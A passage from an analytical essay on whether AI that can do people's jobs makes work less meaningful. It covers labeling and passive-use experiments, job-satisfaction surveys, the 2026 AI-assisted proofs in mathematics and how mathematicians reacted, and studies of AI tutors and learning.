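Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, ran the same experiment in representative surveys of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people in early 2025. Participants read that many people drink too little water and that a campaign needed a slogan. They rated how meaningful it would be to help evaluate slogans, averaging about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Then they all judged the same three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. A randomly chosen half believed that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half believed that AI marketing software had. Afterwards everyone rated the meaning of the task again and could suggest a slogan of their own.

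| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in meaning, in points on the 7-point scale | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Change in the share who suggested a slogan, in percentage points | −0.5 | −4.4 | −3.4 |

(The combined estimates leave out the weights that make the American sample representative, so they are not simple averages of the two countries.)

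The loss of meaning is tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations, and could be chance in each country separately. In the Netherlands, ratings fell by 0.47 points even among people who thought a professional had written the slogans, so judging slogans lowered ratings far more than the AI label did. The effect on effort is larger. About 26 percent of all participants suggested a slogan, so a drop of 3.4 percentage points means about 13 percent fewer contributions. Nearly all of the drop comes from the Dutch sample, although the difference between the countries could also be chance.

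The participants most relevant for Gans's purposes are those with jobs, who made up only about half of the sample. The AI label reduced meaning by only about 0.03 points among them, compared with 0.15 points among people who were not working. Again, the difference may be due to chance, but the result gives little reason to think that employees react more strongly than everyone else.

The participants also had less faith in the AI than Gans's workers do. The AI label lowered their trust in the author's ability to write a good slogan by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and they rated the slogans slightly lower. The translator feels unnecessary because the model's version is better than hers, so someone who thinks the AI writes poor slogans should feel more needed. Yet fewer participants offered a slogan when they saw the AI label. Perhaps they assumed the campaign had no use for human ideas,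 or cared less about a campaign that hadn't bothered to hire a writer. Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between such explanations.

Abel and Johnson (2025) found the opposite effect on effort. They had 654 Americans read the beginning of a short story written by GPT-4, and told some of them that a human had written it. Participants could then copy text in exchange for reading the ending. Those who believed an AI had written the story typed about 19 percent more words per minute. But only people who chose to keep reading did the typing, and they were copying text to earn the ending, whereas writing a slogan means contributing an idea of one's own. An AI label might well discourage people from adding ideas without reducing their effort on other tasks.

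People may also try less hard with AI because extra effort achieves less. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave professional illustrators an AI assistant. Their pictures improved faster at first, but each later hour of work added much less than it would have without AI. Many of the illustrators chose to save time and accept a worse final picture. They could have done this without feeling unnecessary, simply because more work would have gained them little. The slogan experiment can't show how much of the drop in effort happened for this reason.

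In Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, Nikolova and her co-authors caution that the task was short and that nobody worked with an AI. They think even small effects could add up for employees who see AI-made material every day. That is possible, but employees could equally get used to it.

### Copying from an AI or working with it

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment that Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues published in Scientific Reports in 2026. They recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks like those they did at work. For the first task, one group wrote unaided, another used AI actively, developing their own ideas with its help, and a third used it passively, copying and pasting what it produced. Everyone then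 did a second task without AI.

The passive users felt nearly 20 percent less ownership of what they produced than people who wrote unaided. Their confidence in their own ability and their sense of meaning were nearly 10 percent lower, and both were still lower after the second task. The active users did not differ meaningfully from those who wrote unaided.

The passive users enjoyed the first task more than the other participants did and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29 percent. They then wrote the second text without AI and were 21 percent less satisfied with it than people who had written both without AI. Yin thinks copying an AI's text makes employees feel unneeded, because they see for themselves that an AI can do the task and might replace them.

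Gans's explanation does not easily account for the active users. They had also seen an AI write something like what their employer pays them to write, yet their sense of meaning held up. Most of the unaided group had probably seen this too, since few communications professionals in the mid-2020s can have been unaware of ChatGPT. The passive users differed from both other groups in having done hardly anything, and a person who pastes in someone else's text has little to feel proud of, whoever wrote it. Active users may still have come away believing that the AI needed them, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

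The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so the "lingering" effects were measured only a few minutes later. Other studies have broadly similar results. In *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) compared AI-assisted with manual work among 408 people and found less meaning and ownership with AI, though the loss was smaller for people who were satisfied with their jobs. According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, passive participation in the early stages of creative work can reduce both satisfaction and quality, and stronger writers may suffer more when they have no part in the creative decisions. Nikolova and colleagues cite Zhang and Amos (2026), who asked people to imagine doing creative work in different ways. People thought correcting an AI's output, which many translators now do for a living, was less meaningful than doing everything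 themselves, mostly because they expected less autonomy and less use of their skills.

Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people go back to working without AI. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* describes their four studies, in which more than 3,500 people wrote Facebook posts, emails and performance reviews or came up with ideas, with or without AI. The AI improved the work. Performance reviews, for example, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people who had used AI moved on to a different task without it, their motivation was 11 percent lower on average and their boredom 20 percent higher, while those who had worked without AI throughout felt much the same as before.

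The boredom seems to come from the contrast between working with AI and working without it. People felt less in control while the AI was helping. When they worked alone, they regained that feeling but got bored. If boredom came from feeling replaceable, it should have been worst while the AI was doing the work. An employee who writes emails with AI in the morning and has to write a report unaided in the afternoon may dislike the report because it is slow compared with the morning's work.

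### What colleagues and customers believe

Workers can also lose social standing when other people think a machine does their job. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in early 2024 about their work and what it might be like with an AI they imagined. The eight software and data specialists and the eight doctors expected better working hours but a worse social image, because others would wrongly assume that the AI handled most of their tasks. The waiters, bartender and other service staff expected their hours to stay the same but their standing to rise because they would be working with advanced technology.

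These are the expectations of two dozen people, most of whom had barely or never used AI. But they suggest that workers could lose status, one of the items on Jahoda's list, even if their work doesn't change. Patients who believe a computer made the diagnosis may thank their doctor less, even when she made it alone. Being thanked seems to matter, since respect and praise from the boss were among the strongest correlates of feeling useful in the European survey.

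*The New Social Image* comes closer to Gans's question because it varies how good the AI is. Fifty people read descriptions of an employee working in a team with an AI whose competence and initiative varied. A highly competent and proactive AI could reduce the sense of owning the work and of having a meaningful job. Gans would predict this result, but the sample is very small, the participants were imagining the job, and the AI in the descriptions was already doing some of it.

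### Surveys of people at work

If knowing about AI made jobs much less worthwhile, national surveys of job satisfaction might show it, but so far they hardly do. In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) used a Finnish government survey of 5,742 employees in 2023 and found no systematic link between how much people used AI and how satisfied they were with their jobs. People who worked with AI themselves were more likely to feel enthusiastic and energetic at work, especially if AI was an essential part of the job. Fear of being replaced by technology was about as common in 2023 as in 2018, and employees with this fear were no more likely than others to change occupation or become unemployed afterwards.

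The most likely reason for the lack of a link is that few Finns were using AI. Only 9 percent worked with it themselves, and 71 percent said their workplace didn't use it at all. Fewer than 2 percent said without reservation that it was essential to their job. Bryson and colleagues warn that with so few users a real effect could be hard to detect. They also suggest that Finns worry less because they trust their institutions and have a good safety net. Employees who used AI were more engaged, but that may be because enthusiastic employees were the first to try it.

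Similarly, according to The Debrief (2025), researchers who examined two decades of data from a large German panel survey found no significant harm to job satisfaction, life satisfaction or mental health in the occupations that AI affects most. Nikolova and colleagues, however, report that the same research linked working directly with AI to slightly lower wellbeing. In an earlier version, Giuntella, König and Stella (2023) found that workers exposed to AI worried more about job security and their finances but were not more anxious or depressed.

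Such surveys may have come too early. Nikolova and colleagues cite an estimate that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, but for only 5.2 percent of all working hours. In the European countries surveyed, the figure was between 1.5 and 2.8 percent. Most of the satisfaction data are older, from a time when models made enough mistakes that a competent professional could dismiss them. An office worker in 2023 might have used ChatGPT without thinking that it could do the job. The translator could think so only after the model translated a court ruling better than she did.

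A change in satisfaction can also be brief. In a 2023 experiment described by Nikolova and colleagues, Noy and Zhang gave some of 444 professionals access to ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks. Those with access worked faster, wrote better and reported higher job satisfaction, but the gain in satisfaction had disappeared two weeks later. If people get used to having a capable assistant that quickly, they might also get used to being replaceable, though nobody has followed them for long enough to know.

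### What it would take to make people leave

One way to see how much people value their jobs is to ask how much money would persuade them to leave. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers were asked whether they would leave their job in return for a guaranteed income, which varied in steps of a tenth of their pay. Most would leave for their current salary or less, but 20 percent would stay even if offered 120 percent of their pay. This share was about the same for low earners (21 percent) and high earners (22 percent).

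Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most in their job.

| Main reason for valuing the job | Share of workers | If they left with a guaranteed income |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 57% would volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 79% would turn to leisure or travel |
| Colleagues and belonging | 23% | 51% would volunteer or care for others |
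| Recognition and prestige | 17% | 55% would start a business or look for another job |

The typical worker who valued purpose wanted 80 percent of their pay to leave, compared with 70 percent for those who valued money and 60 percent for those who valued prestige. Jacobs suggests that people who want prestige are more willing to leave because they can look for it elsewhere. After adjusting for income, occupation and country, the gap between the purpose and money groups shrinks to only about two percentage points, or five to six counting people who refused every offer.

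People who thought AI was likely to automate their job would accept less money to leave it. The amount they required fell by two to four percentage points of pay for each standard deviation increase in how likely they thought automation was, and it fell most among those who valued purpose or their colleagues.

Jacobs's finding that such workers want less money is consistent with Gans's prediction that they want more. When a job loses some of its meaning, it takes more pay to keep someone in it (Gans's prediction) and less income to make them leave (Jacobs's finding). In the invented example, the translator gets 150 euros in pay and 50 in meaning each day, so it would take 200 euros a day to make her leave. If the machine's arrival reduces the meaning to 20 and her pay stays the same, it would take only 170. The model also implies a steeper fall among workers who valued purpose, because they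 had more meaning to lose.

Job insecurity would produce the same pattern. Someone who expects to be dismissed next year has good reason to accept a modest guaranteed income now, because they have less future pay and purpose to lose. Jacobs points out that personality might also be the cause, since pessimists may both expect automation and settle for less. Another limitation is that the amounts in Jacobs's survey were hypothetical, whereas the refugees in Bangladesh gave up real money to go on working.

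Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs has a post there as well as at Oxford. A company that expects to automate jobs has an interest in how the public thinks about losing them. Still, the conclusion that a basic income may not replace what people get from work is not obviously convenient for an AI company.

### An experiment that would test it directly

The studies give Gans's prediction weak support. People react badly to work that an AI has mostly done for them, but that is different from objecting to useful work that an AI could have done. The studies of labels, copying and going back to unaided work all change something besides whether workers know an AI could do their task, such as how good the output seems, how much people do themselves or how tedious the next task feels. The surveys don't change the work, but they can't establish cause and effect.

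A direct test would keep the work the same and change only what people know. Chandler and Kapelner's task of marking tumour cells would be a good starting point if a hospital used the results. The researchers would hire people for several weeks and show each of them a demonstration of AI. One group would see a program mark the cells as accurately as a trained person. Another would see an equally impressive program do something unrelated, such as forecast the weather, so that general excitement or gloom about AI would affect both groups. A third group would hear that other people were waiting to do the work if they stopped, which would show whether being replaceable hurts in itself or only when the replacement is a machine. Everyone would then mark cells without AI for the same hospital.

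At the end, the researchers would ask each person for the lowest pay they would accept for another week and hold them to the answer, as Hussam and colleagues did in the refugee camps. If Gans is right, people who saw the program mark cells should ask for higher pay or quit more often, while still rating the work as useful as the other groups do. If all three groups ask for the same pay, people either don't value making a difference as such or don't think about it while they are busy.

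The experiment would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.07 standard deviations in the slogan study. Researchers would also learn little from it about people who have done a job for thirty years, since temporary workers have much less invested in being needed. To study long-serving employees, an employer could show some randomly chosen teams a tool that does their job well, leave everyone's work as it is, and compare them with the other teams over the following year. The main difficulty would be persuading the staff that the company didn't plan to buy the tool.

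## Mathematicians in 2026

An employer would find it hard to show staff a tool that does their job without changing the job, but something like this happened to research mathematicians in 2026. AI companies released proofs of problems that people had worked on for decades, while university mathematicians kept teaching the same students for the same salaries. The mathematicians also had less room to doubt the AI's work than the translator has with a court ruling, because a computer could check many of the proofs line by line.

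### From May to November

The best-known results came within seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Released by |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart | OpenAI |
| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain algebraic functions have an inverse | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic |
| 8 September | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down | OpenAI |
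| 6 October | Hundreds of papers on open problems | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers | Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude |
| 24 November | Proof that the work of multiplying two large n × n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4 | OpenAI |

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to count the famous problems mathematicians solved each year. They solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with any stated use of AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. By this count, the number solved without AI fell from about three a year to none. Either AI solved the problems first, or the mathematicians who solve such problems now use it.

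Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI. The true share is probably higher, since the mathematician Johannes Schmitt says some authors hide their use.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the true count differs from the prediction by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this difference cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and that the limit for larger numbers x grows in proportion to √x times the logarithm of x. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

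Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Yates reports that the organisations responsible for Lean announced the next day that the proof had passed, and other mathematicians ran it independently. Checking a result of this importance usually takes months.

### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge had planned since his student days to attack the hypothesis, and had tried to learn every technique that might help. In 2026 he worked on it with an unreleased version of Claude. He knew a simplified problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he looked for a setting in the real problem where they might do the same. Much of what followed came from Claude. An earlier proof of an analogous statement uses a function that vanishes several times over at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole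 numbers. Claude proposed imitating this with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, about √X of them when the argument concerns numbers up to X (a thousand for numbers up to a million). Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Quanta Magazine judged that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Some months earlier, Anthropic staff asked a research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it produced a different result about prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the people involved did little more than encourage Claude. Anthropic says that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied the paper to understand what was new in it, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

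So in one case the mathematician chose the approach, and in the other he mostly read the result. It is hard to say how much difference Alpöge made in November, because we can't know what would have happened without him. But a rival, OpenAI, was not far behind. In October it had released a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, with no human author listed. Without Alpöge, the November result might have come only a few months later.

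He did not finish explaining the proof. It would run to more than 250,000 pages if written out for people, and Pagel points out that nobody has read it. One expert, discussing Alpöge's short summary, told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

### Twelve years without AI

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proof online, a draft by Alessandro Masullo on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of problems. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) describes the draft as "all human, with no AI". The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it closely for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, and to announce the proof only after enough people had checked it.

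财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), an article by a Chinese news agency, reports that Masullo had worked on the 940-page draft for about twelve years, since he was Conrad's graduate student. Masullo said that the draft was not fit to submit or circulate and that he knew it contained many errors. About eight hours after its release, mathematicians reading it with AI reported that one important calculation might be wrong, that another step did not follow, and that the part meant to deliver the final conclusion was still a placeholder. Conrad said that a major revision was under way.

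Nobody yet knows whether Masullo's approach works. Before 20 November, a correct version would have settled the most famous question in mathematics. That question is now settled, but a correct version might still be useful, because a number theorist can read 940 pages and might learn from them why the hypothesis is true. That could matter a great deal to other mathematicians, though most people would not spend twelve years hoping for it.

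### Grief, anger and second thoughts

Many mathematicians were most upset by the result about fluids. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote afterwards that he did not expect ever again to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". Gans's model puts a value on this loss, which Aaronson described without being given a hypothetical scenario.

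Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. He warned them that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine reports that the audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions. Some of the anger may have been at Ono himself, since his company works on what he was warning them about.

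*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student who wrote in July that he was suffering "a profound spiritual crisis". He feared that human mathematics would become a quaint craft that no longer advanced the field. Lee Sedol gave much the same reason for leaving Go, but he had already played professionally for more than twenty years.

Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, finds that the people he talks to worry less about jobs than about what doing mathematics will feel like. Most of them chose the subject because they enjoy thinking, and their best moments come when they get lost in a problem in the shower or at a blackboard with a colleague. It is hard to keep struggling with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. Chess players are not allowed to use engines during a game, but a mathematician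 working alone has no such rule and has to keep resisting the temptation.

Some mathematicians were more positive. Alpöge called the proof a dawn. Yates felt shivers when he read the announcement, though he also compared it to waking up to find that a mountain outside the window had gone. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, expects the community to emerge stronger.

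There is less evidence about what people have done than about how they feel. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that some young people are having second thoughts about going into mathematics, but they do not say how many. Most other accounts come from people who wrote essays or spoke to journalists, and mathematicians who took the news calmly had less reason to do either. This winter's applications to doctoral programmes will be better evidence.

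### Understanding as the job

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, of MIT's mathematics department, want the profession to give up what they call its "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to be first and to have the most papers. A model can now produce a decent result within an hour, so readers can learn little about an author from a paper. They want mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, decide which questions matter, repair the existing literature and keep a shared culture alive. Departments would hire mainly on the basis of talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring.

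They are more specific than most about how mathematicians would still be paid. Students have had excellent free lectures online for years and still come to class, so universities should go on paying teachers. Some professorships are funded by donations that universities generally cannot use for anything else. Companies will need people to apply mathematics, including in AI safety, and society has long supported pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge.

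The donations are the most secure of these because they do not depend on what AI can do, but they pay for only some of the posts. Teaching is also fairly secure for now, but a university can hire someone to teach calculus without giving them two free days a week to think about prime numbers. The public's support for knowledge could continue or shrink, since a ministry might decide that AI now supplies that knowledge. Etingof and Gerovitch would answer that the purpose was always for people to know and understand things, not only to have more theorems on record.

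That answer depends on people being needed for the understanding. AI has already started to take over some of the work they propose, as it has with theorem-proving. A community project led by Kevin Buzzard had been translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean since 2024, and Anthropic reports that Claude completed a full version in 11 days. Readers using AI found the problems in Masullo's draft within hours. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* notes that mathematicians already report that chatbots explain some papers better than the people who wrote them. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes judging students by what they have helped the mathematical community understand, but concedes that judgement and synthesis may not remain uniquely human.

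A stricter view of proof would make the human part indispensable. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so 17 million lines of code that nobody understands do not qualify. On this definition, the first real proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still to come, and Masullo could yet write it. But the definition doesn't change what other mathematicians can do with the code. Every result that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional in November, whether or not anyone understood why the hypothesis is true, so a funder who wanted those results now has them.

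### Were theorems ever the product?

David Bessis, who left academic mathematics and founded a machine-learning company, thinks the profession had misdescribed itself long before AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he separates "official math", the chain of deductions from axioms to theorems, from "secret math", the intuitions and mental habits that guide mathematicians. His evidence is his own work. The theorem he ranks as his second best was easy to prove and not much harder to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it simple to express. He never submitted the paper containing it to a journal, but he made his name by using one of its definitions to solve a well-known problem. He calls the David who solved the problem a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

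If Bessis is right, mathematicians can lose theorem-proving and keep what mattered. But universities paid for the theorems. Hiring committees gave the best jobs to whoever had proved the hardest ones, and in his words definitions earned "zero points". Outsiders could count theorems but not intuitions. Now that theorems are easy to produce, committees have lost their measure, and a government that believed it was paying for theorems may see no reason to continue. This worries Bessis, who is also sad about a way of life he had already left.

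His argument also dates from April, when it was easier to assume that AI would take over the official part and leave the rest. In November, Claude's idea of how long the chain should be amazed Alpöge. That idea looks more like secret math than like filling in a proof someone had already outlined.

Avigad, a professor of mathematics and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon, is more cheerful. He objects to the assumption that AI for mathematics means asking a model to prove theorems, and wants mathematicians to take a much broader view of how they could use AI. He also reminds them that earlier mathematicians thought the subject was dying. In 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel, a leading number theorist, feared that "senseless abstraction" would destroy mathematics before the end of the century, but today's mathematicians were trained in the methods he hated.

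But Siegel lost that argument to other mathematicians, who went on to fill the university posts. His example shows that mathematicians can come to love mathematics that their predecessors found ugly, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone will employ them. Avigad's essay appeared on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's result on fluids. The broader role he describes is still possible, but the result probably made it harder to justify to a dean.

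Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, imagines a more modest role. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he pictures a mathematician selecting from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and writing a book about it, and he would give more credit to people who explain results than to those who generate them. Few specialised mathematics books earn enough to live on, so universities would still have to pay these authors. In 2000, Gowers correctly predicted that computers would be very helpful to mathematicians within two or three decades, but he expected them to help "while not doing anything particularly clever".

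*Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) suggests that funding will probably come from people who want to use the results. Pure mathematics would then follow the demands of applied work, as mathematics did in ancient Babylon. This role has the most obvious source of funding, but it would appeal least to someone who loves prime numbers for their own sake.

### Priests, monks and people who refuse

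Logan Graves, whom Kasirzadeh calls a mathematical philosopher, thinks the era of human mathematicians is ending or already over. He proposes that they become something like priests and later monks. Monks have usually lived on gifts or on other work, and a small number of mathematicians could do the same. Swiss watchmakers found rich customers for an obsolete method, but they were selling an object the buyer could wear. Anyone can use a proof once it is public, so nobody needs to buy one.

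Some mathematicians refuse to use AI at all. Etingof and Gerovitch call them "AI-vegan" and want colleagues to respect the choice. But these mathematicians will have fewer papers, which will hurt them with committees that count papers. Chess solved this problem by banning engines from tournaments. The nearest equivalent in mathematics may be the hiring process that Etingof and Gerovitch recommend for other reasons. An hour of questions at a blackboard shows what a candidate understands without help, and someone who has worked unaided for years might do well. But chess players are paid by people who want to watch them compete, and few people would pay to watch a mathematician being examined.

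### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that achievement is part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation creates "achievement gaps" by removing chances to achieve. They say people achieve something when they bring about a valuable result through their own competence, and that the achievement means more if they chose to give up time or comfort for it. Their argument mirrors an older one, that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous machine does harm. Similarly, there may be nobody to congratulate when it does something valuable.

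The disproof of the unit distance conjecture left a gap of this kind. Gowers pointed out that the model had drawn on difficult mathematics by people, but thought no human should get credit for the solution. Since then, OpenAI has signed its papers "OpenAI", Anthropic has listed Claude, and Google DeepMind has continued to name its researchers. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, reserves credit for people. One of its drafters, David Holmes, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine things such as having the idea, writing the text and being embarrassed if someone found a mistake. People can still feel that embarrassment over a proof they did not find, though it is harder for them to take pride in it.

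Lucas Scripter has pointed out that the achievement gap argument can be a weak or a strong claim. The weak claim is that automation removes some chances to achieve things at work. The strong claim is that it removes more of them than it creates.

Mathematics in 2026 supports the weak claim. Only one person or team can be first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and everyone else who had hoped to be first lost that chance on the same day.

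The strong claim is harder to judge, because there have been gains. As a student, Alpöge had planned to put off the hypothesis for decades, and he might never have solved it alone. But his credit is also uncertain. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from before AI and that the institute has not decided what to do. There is also new work for people who like explaining. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts have already explained the October proof of the weaker statement. Turning Alpöge's 250,000 pages into 300 that a colleague could follow would be valuable and extremely difficult.

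These gains go to few people. Alpöge had an unreleased model because he works for the company that built it. Most mathematicians never expected to solve a famous problem, and took pride in proving a solid theorem every year or two that twenty specialists would care about. Chances to do that were far more common, and they are the ones most affected by a model that can produce a decent result in an hour. Doctoral students are in the worst position, since a thesis is supposed to be their first real result. A professor can at least look back on work that needed doing when she did it. So the strong claim is probably true for people starting out, and could be false for the few who have the best models or a talent for explaining mathematics.

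Whether mathematicians' work stays meaningful also depends on what counts as a valuable result. A student who spends a year proving something that a model proved last week has shown competence and effort. She has added almost nothing if only the theorem counts, but she has achieved a good deal if the result includes her own understanding and that of the people she explains it to. This is why the dispute over whether theorems were ever the product of mathematics matters in practice.

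### Mathematics as a hobby

Masullo is a clear example of Scripter's point, in the 2026 paper, that people cannot always replace a source of meaning that grew out of their own history. He could take up other absorbing problems, but he would not have a twelve-year history with them.

The pleasure Avigad describes seems easier to keep, since getting lost in a problem requires only time and a pencil. People who do not need to be first could do mathematics as others play chess or knit. But a knitter can learn from a neighbour in a few weekends, whereas someone who wants to enjoy modern number theory needs years of teaching and other people who can follow the argument. Universities now pay for both, so if the paid posts disappeared, the hobby would gradually get harder to take up. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* attributes mathematical excellence to a vast network of people and institutions,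 and Gowers fears a state in which no community of human experts is left.

Students who start a mathematics degree in 2027 will have less to mourn than Hampshire or Masullo, because they will never have expected to be needed to prove theorems. They will still need teachers who know the subject well, and those teachers will probably have to find some of their own reasons for learning it.

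## How AI assistants can support skill and agency

Students who start a mathematics degree in 2027 will have an assistant that can do every exercise their teachers set. When they ask it for help, it could write out the solution, give a hint, or ask which they want. Whoever builds or configures the assistant has to choose a default, and that choice may affect what the students can do on their own years later.

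Using AI may also affect people's agency, meaning their capacity to set their own aims, make their own decisions and act on them. AI can increase a person's agency without building their skill. A baker who has an AI build her shop's website learns nothing about code, but she can now sell cakes online, which she had wanted to do for years. A junior programmer who hands over the same job misses practice he needs for his career. Researchers have mostly measured skill, usually by letting people work with AI and then testing them without it.

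### A mathematics chatbot that gives answers or hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. The trial covered about fifty classrooms in three year groups, with four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised mathematics without AI. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

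| Compared with students who had no AI | Grades while practising | Grades on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Students used GPT Base as a crutch, and the hints in GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm. But students with GPT Tutor did far better in practice and not clearly better on the exam, so practice grades were a very poor guide to what students had learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, even the high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

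Adults also did worse after AI help in three experiments with 1,222 Americans by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the largest, participants solved eleven fraction problems, and about half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the answers ready. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used the sidebar version solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others. The gap was wider with reading questions, where people who had lost the assistant got 76 percent right and skipped 8 percent, compared with 89 percent and 1 percent for the others.

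In the fractions experiment, most of the loss was among people who had asked for answers.

| How people used the assistant | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers (189 people) | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification (82) | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it (37) | 89% | 7% |
| Had no assistant (277) | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about fractions, although they had done about as well as everyone else on a short test beforehand. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, and the session took about 15 minutes. Nobody knows whether those who asked for answers would still have done worse the next day. Liu and colleagues suspect that instant answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. That would fit with Wu and colleagues'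 finding that people who had written with AI were bored by their next task without it.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 professional programmers who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a set of ready-made functions for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had a chat assistant that could write all of the code. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

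The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15 percent of the total, although the paper reports 17 percent. They did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors while working and had to fix them, which was probably how they learned.

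Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
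| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and curious programmers may both ask better questions and score higher on quizzes. Still, the people who asked only about concepts scored 26 points higher than those who had the assistant do everything, and they took two and a half minutes longer. If the way they worked caused even part of that difference, it helped them learn more for little extra time.

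The AI agents of 2026 would probably harm learning more in the same experiment. A programmer who types a question into a chat window has to work out what she doesn't understand. An agent can read the task, write the code and test it without a question from her, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less that way.

### Trials in which AI helped people learn

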